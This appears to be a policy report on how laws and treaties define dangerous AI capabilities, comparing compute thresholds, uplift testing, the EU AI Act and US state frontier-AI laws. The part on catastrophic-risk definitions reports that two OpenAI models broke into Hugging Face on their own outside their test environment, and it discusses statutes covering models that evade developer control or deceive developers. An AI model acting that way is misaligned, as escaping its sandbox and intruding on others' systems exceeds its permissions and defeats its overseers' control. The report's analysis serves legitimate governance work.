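# Defining Dangerous AI Capabilities in Binding Law and Treaties

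## What a legal definition of dangerous capability has to do

Governments have begun to write laws that apply to an artificial intelligence model because of what it can do. They are worried about abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems without human guidance. Such a law needs a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a legal duty, restriction or ban begins to apply. Somebody must then be able to tell whether a given model has reached that threshold.

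Developers wrote many of the early thresholds themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would treat severe risks as intolerable. Most such thresholds are in safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if they appear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the frameworks of leading developers and found that the thresholds differ substantially and often rest on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. A company can use loose wording in a policy that it interprets and revises itself, but a statute must be precise enough to hold up when someone who stands to lose money under it disputes its meaning.

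### From computing power to harm

A legislature wants to prevent harm, meaning deaths, injuries and the destruction of property. The computing power used to train a model produces capability, capability contributes to risk, and risk sometimes turns into harm. A law can attach its duties at any point in this chain.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American measures, would take about 44,000 such chips twelve weeks. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can verify it.

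Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, but compute is an imprecise measure of capability. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Measuring the capability itself avoids this problem, but a developer has to train the model first and then design tests that capture what it can do.

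Capability is still some way from risk, which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. Two equally able models carry different risks if anyone can download one of them while the other runs behind a monitored service. The number of people who want to misuse a model matters too, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) faults capability thresholds for often neglecting such outside factors. Anterola and colleagues put them into a formula. For any one route to harm,

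expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm done by a success. The model's contribution is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, added up over all routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, that 1% succeed, and that each success costs $10 million. Expected harm is $100 million. If a new model raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm rises to $300 million, and the model accounts for $200 million of it.

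The arithmetic is easy, but the real numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime currently costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence is too thin to support any figure. Aviation has a mature version of this approach, in which US regulators limit the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. They can do this because, as the industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, aviation has empirical data and well-understood ways of failing.

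Harm can be counted, but only after it happens. Laws in California and New York set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the same numbers. The bill refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of that outcome so that it can apply before the harm occurs, but this standard again requires estimating risk.

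Each step away from harm therefore makes measurement easier but less accurate. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on stacked proxies tend to drift from their purpose. One cause is the Goodhart effect, in which a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to target it. A published list of exam questions is easier to target than compute, which Heim and Koessler think is fairly resistant because a developer who uses less of it to stay under a threshold will generally get a weaker model.

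Koessler and colleagues would use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, capability to decide which of those models need safeguards, and risk estimates to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. They argue only that capability tracks risk better than compute does, and that evaluators can measure it more reliably than risk.

### The six parts of a definition

A capability definition needs six parts if an official is to apply it without making anything up: the ability, the test, the passing level, the baseline, the date or version, and the decision-maker. One phrase to consider is "substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make a biological weapon", which condenses part of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023). President Biden signed the order in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but the wording is still in use. *Frontier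 AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) warns that AI systems may "substantially lower barriers to entry" for advanced biological work.

| Part | What it has to settle | What the phrase supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Who can do what with the model's help | Non-experts making a biological weapon; no account of who is a non-expert or which steps count as making |
| Test | The procedure that reveals the ability | Nothing |
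| Passing level | How much is too much | The word "substantially" |
| Baseline | What the person could do without the model | Nothing |
| Date or version | Which release of the model, which edition of the test, and what the baseline includes on that date | Nothing |
| Decision-maker | Whose finding counts in law | Nothing |

Filling in the table takes a lot of work, and reasonable people would fill it in differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does so for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It defines a non-expert in biology as someone who has passed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but has not finished a degree in the life sciences. It defines making a weapon as a chain of steps that includes obtaining materials, producing the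 agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. It counts only scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would exceed the figure in the California law but fall outside this test.

The study measured uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Uplift is measured against a baseline, the tools and knowledge a person is assumed to have without the model. Here the baseline was an ordinary internet search engine. Some participants wrote attack plans with the search engine and others with the model, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. One group planned without the model and then revised with it, so that the researchers could separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one. Even with this careful design, the graded plans are only a proxy for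 completed attacks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers also publish the score of the AI working alone, beside those of the human alone and the two together.

Gupta and colleagues set the passing level at "material" uplift, meaning an improvement that is statistically significant and of meaningful size. By one measure, their study found expert-level instruction across the weapon types, but it confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Whether it shows a substantially lowered barrier for biology therefore depends on what that phrase means. The study contains evidence of one if the phrase means giving instructions as good as an expert's, but did not confirm one if it means improving on what non-experts manage with a search engine. The phrase gives no reason to prefer either reading. Replacing "substantial" with "material" does not help by itself. *Evaluating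 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for basing its threshold on "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift that is.

The baseline for comparison is also unsettled. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) observes that many company frameworks compare a new model with AI models already available. A model may seem much more dangerous when compared with a search engine than with last year's chatbot.

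Most testing is cheaper than a study with human participants. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions used to score models. Over time, benchmarks become saturated, meaning that most leading models score near the maximum and the results no longer show which is better. A law that refers to a benchmark score has to specify which edition of the benchmark it means and what happens when that edition is saturated.

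Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Two teams can test the same model and report different abilities because one tried harder. Executive Order 14110 dealt with part of this problem by covering models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks, and by counting a model even if its developer had added safeguards before release. The shorter phrase has neither provision, so a developer could argue that only the safeguarded version matters.

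Evidence about what models can do also goes out of date. Gupta and colleagues describe a trial by the research organisation RAND in which teams playing attackers planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The trial covered models as of summer 2023, so it is poor evidence about any model released in 2026.

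Finally, a legal definition has to establish who decides whether a model meets it. Executive Order 14110 had the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions for its reporting duty. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer could therefore decide whether to report by counting operations, without interpreting the word "substantially." Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, by contrast names the agencies and calls for a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, but does not define the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order left the definition to the agencies, with a deadline of August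 1.

### Rules, standards and the cost of a mistake

Lawyers have long described this choice as one between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while an adjudicator sets a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what someone did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards are harder to follow because people must predict how an adjudicator will read them.

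A threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, while "substantially lowers the barrier" is a standard. The rule will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The standard could in principle get every case right, but a developer about to release a model has to guess how an official will later interpret "substantially". Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, so a long list of factors is still a standard if someone weighs them only after the event.

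How precise a law must be depends on the consequences of breaking it. In the United States this is partly a constitutional matter, because courts can strike down a law for vagueness if it gives no fair notice of what it covers or lets enforcers apply it as they like. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Illinois village's ordinance requiring shops to hold a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Court said that economic regulation faces a looser test, since businesses can be expected to read the law in advance and may be able to ask the authorities what it means, and that civil penalties make imprecision less serious. But it added that the ordinance's "prohibitory and stigmatizing effect" might justify a fairly strict test, even though the penalty was nominally a civil fine.

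Criminal law requires a more precise definition. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) describes a prosecution under a ban on substances "substantially similar" to controlled drugs. The ban failed for vagueness in that case because scientists disagreed about whether the substance was chemically analogous to a controlled one. A prosecutor relying on "substantially lowers the barrier" could face the same objection if experts on biological weapons disagreed about whether a model met that standard. Vagueness challenges are hard to win, and drafters can guard against them by replacing a vague adjective with a list or by requiring proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

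In laws on AI models, the consequences range from reporting duties to fines, bans and prison. Rough wording is tolerable for a reporting duty, because a developer whose harmless model is covered by mistake only files an unnecessary report. Fines require wording that a company's lawyers can apply in advance. A ban can take a product away from everyone who uses it; in 2026 the US government required the developer Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Prison sentences require the clearest definition, and the passing level is probably the hardest of the six parts to make that clear.

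### Four ways to draft and four disputes

Drafters have four main ways to write the definition. They can set a fixed number in the text, usually an amount of training compute, which gives certainty but leaves the ability itself out of the definition. They can describe the ability in words and let a court or agency work out the details. They can let a technical body set the test and the passing level, and revise both without a new statute. Or they can define the harm, as California and New York do, and have developers identify the capabilities that might cause it.

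People who agree that the law should restrict dangerous models disagree on four questions. Are the tests good enough to use in law? What should a model's help be compared with? Who decides when a developer and a government disagree about a particular model? What changes when the parties are states, which may refuse to let anyone else test their models?

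## How laws in force define the models they regulate

Four laws single out the most powerful AI models for special duties: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). As of December 2026, the first two are in effect, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. None contains a capability threshold that an official could apply simply by testing a model. Each uses a substitute, and the European Union's is very different from the one in the three American laws.

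### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and puts extra duties on the providers of those "with systemic risk". Two definitions in *Article 3*, from the European Commission's official online edition of the Act, determine which models these are. "High-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. "Systemic risk" is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on the model.

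This definition is wide because it sets no threshold for deaths or financial loss, and it could cover discrimination by a popular model as easily as an epidemic. The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary compliance guide published in July 2025, is more specific. It lists four risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

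The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two routes by which a model can enter the regulated class. The first covers models with high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the article names no specific tool or benchmark. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has high-impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise, under a separate procedure in the Act. That threshold is a tenth of the American figure. About 4,400 of the A100 chips used in the earlier calculation would take twelve weeks to perform that many operations.

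The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, explains the reasoning behind the number. It describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as technology changes. Besides the main training run, developers have to count the compute used for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and for generating synthetic training data.

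The other route is a decision by the Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can designate a model that has capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of the first route. It has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
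- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users have access;
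- the number of registered end users.

Only the fifth criterion is directly about what a model can do. The first three describe how much went into making it, and the last two describe how many people use it. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, and the only number it gives is the 10,000 users. In Kaplow's terms, the presumption is a rule and the designation power is a standard, despite its long list of criteria. A provider can find out in advance whether its model has passed 10^25 operations, but has to guess how the Commission would weigh a small, efficient model with unusual skill in biology and few users.

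Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that depends mainly on what a system is used for. Rules for stand-alone systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. The Commission's consolidated text marks the passages that the regulation amended, and none are in Article 51, so the 10^25 presumption remains as legislators wrote it in 2024.

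Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models also began as planned, on August 2, 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It can also require a provider to take a model off the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The definition of high-impact capabilities, which had little practical effect for two years, therefore now determines who is exposed to serious penalties.

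### A line that moves with the frontier

That definition does not mention any particular ability. It is a comparison, and the models on the other side of the comparison keep improving.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best models of 2026 score 70 on a fixed test of dangerous knowledge. Model A also scores 70, so it has high-impact capabilities. By 2028 the best models score 90. Model A still scores 70 and can still help with everything it could in 2026, but it no longer matches the most advanced models. On a literal reading, it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it is no safer. On the same reading, a model B released in 2028 with a score of 80 would never have them, even though it is more capable than A.

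The definition of systemic risk makes this worse, because systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Model A's risks therefore stop being systemic on the day it falls behind the most advanced models, even though they may have grown. By 2028 more people will know how to use the model, and developers may have connected it to better tools.

The Act's definition refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, which might help because a court could read it as meaning recorded at a particular time, such as the date the provider put the model on the market. Model A would then stay in the class permanently, while Model B would still be outside it because the best models were already ahead when B came onto the market. In any case, the definition gives no date, which is one of the six parts that a usable definition needs.

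The compute presumption keeps the line partly fixed, because the 10^25 threshold does not rise automatically. If A's developer used more compute than that, the Act continues to presume that A belongs in the class. But the presumption is only a way of establishing that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act still defines by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a provider has a stronger argument each year for rebutting the presumption.

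As chips improve, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so the presumption covers more and more models, while the comparison with the most advanced models still covers only the few leading ones. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to do so. It is not obvious whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep covering a particular dangerous ability. To keep covering only the leading models, it would have to raise the threshold, and older models would no longer be covered. The choice depends on whether the law is about dangerous models or advanced ones, and the text uses how advanced a model is as a proxy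 for how dangerous it is.

Designation by the Commission partly solves this problem. A model's reach is not measured against the most advanced models, so the Commission could keep an ageing model with millions of users in the class because of its impact. Designation based on reach would not cover an ageing model that has few users but a real ability to help make a weapon.

A relative definition still has some merit. Nobody knows in advance everything the newest models can do, and according to the recital, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after release. It therefore makes sense to impose a duty to test frontier models, about which least is known. But that uncertainty is a poor reason to lift safeguards from a model in which testers have already found a dangerous ability, merely because a rival has since built a more capable model.

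California's legislators evidently saw this difficulty. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they call for legislation "to track the frontier" while sparing smaller companies behind it. They also concede that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. California's threshold is a number that stays the same until the Legislature changes it, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models "at the frontier". If legislators respond by raising the number, the California law will also stop covering some models, but only in steps, each after a vote.

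### Three states and one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York and Illinois then copied much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "core regulatory template" shared by all three states. The central definitions in the three statutes are nearly identical, and those of catastrophic risk differ only in punctuation and in how they write numbers.

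All three state laws define a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised model trained only on genetic sequences would not meet this definition, regardless of how much compute its developer used or how good it was at designing a pathogen. The executive order set a separate and much lower threshold for such models, which the states did not adopt.

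The laws then divide developers by revenue. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must write a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments.

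A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford the paperwork, not how capable its models are. A start-up that used investors' money to build a model as capable as any in the world, but had sold little so far, would not need a framework. It would also risk little by breaching the duties that did apply to it, because the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

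New York adopted this template only after enacting a different kind of law. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's model. The harm had to come through either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring at least gross negligence if a human did it. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

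That version also defined the models it covered differently. A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. The law also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. A distilled model can have much of the original's ability after far fewer operations, so this clause covered models that a threshold based on operations alone could miss.

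Governor Hochul was unhappy with the text when she signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the article and put California's definitions in its place. They lowered the casualty threshold from 100 or more to more than 50, which on its own would make the law stricter. But they also removed the ban on deployment and the distillation clause, and cut the maximum fine by 90%.

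The ban was the only provision in these state laws that could have kept a model off the market because of what it might do, but it depended on an undefined term, "unreasonable" risk. Legislators could have defined the term, but they dropped the ban instead. The laws in all three states now consist mainly of duties to write, publish and report.

### Catastrophic risk, clause by clause

The shared definition of catastrophic risk is a single long sentence followed by three exceptions. Most of its phrases narrow it.

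The statute's definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" but does not attach a probability to either adjective. A safety engineer might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people material while a company's lawyers consider it negligible, and the statute does not help to choose between these readings.

The risk must come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Only deployment involves releasing the model, so the definition also covers a model that a company keeps for its own staff, or one whose files a thief might steal.

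The developer's activity must be one that "will materially contribute" to the harm, but it need not be the sole or main cause. The original New York text was more favorable to developers on this point. Where another person did the damage, it held the developer responsible only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and other safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

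The harm must also involve more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Property includes intangible property, so the destruction of valuable data would count, but a fall in the value of shares does not. Without that exclusion, an embarrassing failure that reduced a large company's market value by a few per cent could have qualified as a catastrophe.

The harm must arise "from a single incident", which excludes harm that builds up gradually. If a model helped fraudsters cheat a million people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but if each fraud counts as a separate incident, none would come near the threshold. The EU definition has no such limit and would probably cover this kind of harm, since it spreads at scale.

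The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things. The first is giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is the closest the state laws come to a capability threshold, and they do not define "expert-level". The wording matters because testers can find expert-level instruction without confirming material uplift, as the results of Gupta and colleagues showed. The phrase describes how good the assistance is, not how much it adds to what a person could manage without it. The statutes address that difference only through an exception for information that is already public.

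The second is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. For weapons, it is enough that the model helps a person, but for cyberattacks the model has to act more or less alone. A gang that directed a model step by step through an attack on a region's hospitals would be supervising it, so the attack would seem to fall outside this clause even if 200 patients died. It is hard to see why a legislature would want that result. The drafters may have been thinking of the autonomous systems that worried them most and overlooked criminals who use a capable model as a tool.

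The third is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The statutes do not define control or evasion, and no human crime serves as a reference point here.

The definition excludes public information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

A recent event illustrates how much these clauses exclude. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment, according to 高. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's former rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The intrusion resembles a cyberattack without human supervision, and perhaps an evasion of control as well. Yet the state definition does not count such an intrusion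 as a catastrophe unless it causes more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A developer might not have to report it either, because a "critical safety incident" requires death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An intrusion that hurts nobody would have to fit the last of these, and the developer would be the first to judge whether it did.

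### The capability threshold in between

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; or designation by the Commission | General-purpose model above 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
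| Harm | Significant effect on the EU market, through reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no figures | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California | Same as California |
| Listed conduct | None in the Act's definition; the Code of Practice names four risks | Expert-level help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same as California | Same as California |
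| Who can update the definition | Commission, for the thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from an office in the Department of Financial Services | Legislature, with yearly advice from the state emergency management agency |
| Main penalty | Fines; the AI Office can also require a provider to withdraw a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
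| Start | Enforcement from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

In the table's three American columns, the states use compute to determine which developers are covered and harm to determine what those developers must manage. The table has no row for capability because the states left companies to define it. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses the capability, the test, the threshold and most of the baseline.

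Those choices then gain legal force because a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" is liable for a civil penalty. This arrangement is clever in some ways, since legislators did not have to settle questions that specialists still argue about, and a developer can revise a threshold much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

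Holding companies to frameworks they write themselves also rewards vagueness. For example, one company might promise to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on a named virology benchmark, while a rival promises to add them to any model that gives "meaningful" help to novices. If both release models that score 65% without the safeguards, the first company has clearly broken its framework, but the second can reply that it judged the help not to be meaningful. The statutes don't require thresholds to be measurable or set at any particular level, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first company to use vaguer wording.

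Some provisions, however, discourage evasive frameworks. Publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and embarrass developers whose frameworks are evasive. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each item, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" them. A regulator could use the words "in detail" to demand more specific frameworks. The fines are unlikely to persuade developers, since California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

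Illinois has gone furthest in checking what developers do. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, with no financial stake in the company, to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, but does not have to test a model or judge whether the developer set its thresholds in the right place. This is narrower than Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* suggests when it describes the law as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. A company could pass the audit by faithfully applying a threshold that no foreseeable model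 would reach.

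## The case for a fixed number in the text

A developer that writes its own threshold can make it as vague or as high as it likes. Putting a number in the statute prevents this. People who favour fixed numbers accept that training compute is a rough stand-in for capability, but they think certainty is worth the inaccuracy, at least when a law only has to identify models for closer scrutiny.

### What a number settles

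With a fixed number, developers can know before they start training whether the law will apply to them, because a large training run requires them to set aside chips and money well in advance. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a company can then plan for the law's requirements, for instance by tightening its cybersecurity before there is a model to steal.

A fixed number also gives courts less to argue about, because experts don't have to explain to a judge what a word like "substantially" means. Companies that rent out chips already bill by the chip-hour, and an investigator could calculate from those bills how much computation went into training a model, without seeing its design or training data. Two experts might still differ by a few per cent, but that would matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

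A fixed number also limits favouritism, because it leaves officials little to decide. An official who judges case by case which models are dangerous can be lenient with companies that have friends in government and harsh with others. This argument gets stronger as penalties rise, but heavier penalties also make it more important to identify the right models, which is a difficulty for supporters of a fixed number.

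Training runs that use more compute also cost more money. Heim and Koessler estimate chip costs in 2024 of about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and $7 million for one of 10^25, on optimistic assumptions about rental rates. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption.

Only the developer, its chip supplier and any regulator with the power to demand their records can really check the number. Outsiders mostly have to guess. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had estimated that 33 public models were above 10^25 operations, but it rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range with the American threshold in the middle. The industry also has no standard method of counting. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, since later fine-tuning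 typically added about 1% and, in the largest case they knew of among big models, about 14%. The EU and the American states count fine-tuning too.

### The supercomputer precedent

The United States used a limit of this kind for years. It required licences to export powerful computers, which could help a foreign state design nuclear weapons, and from the early 1990s it rated them in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 190,000 in 2002. From 1996 the limit varied by destination, and the later rows of the table give the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

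| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government had little choice but to raise the limits. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits many office machines would have needed an export licence to be sold to a civilian customer in China. By 2000 officials had committed to reviewing the limits every six months, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000).

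But a given machine still had its military uses. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, about a two-hundredth of the 2002 limit. The limit had risen with the market, and it is not clear that anyone had worked out what the newly freed machines could do. A 1998 law required the President to explain three things to Congress before each increase: whether foreign companies already sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. In *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's auditors at the GAO found that the President's report on the last increase had properly addressed none of the three. The President's report predicted that ten named companies would be selling a suitable server by early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten and found only one that made such a server. The prediction had come from the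 computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit. The Commerce Department disagreed with the auditors and said the administration had reviewed the matter thoroughly.

The number stopped officials from choosing among individual computers below the limit, but companies still lobbied over the limit itself, which weakens the argument about favouritism.

Buyers also found that they could get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into clusters, because the controls applied to single machines. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". How far clusters could replace supercomputers was disputed, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that the two were not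 comparable.

The government eventually dropped the metric. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips could by then do in bulk for video and sound, and so overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by up to a factor of two. It also failed to separate them from vector supercomputers, specialised machines with greater military value. The new formula, in force from April 24, 2006, counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

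Replacing the old metric took years, partly because Congress had written it into the 1998 law. In January 2001 President Clinton said that the controls no longer had a meaningful standard and that he would like to end them, but he kept them because the statute required it. Officials also overlooked one section of the regulations through several rounds of increases, leaving its level at 500 MTOPS.

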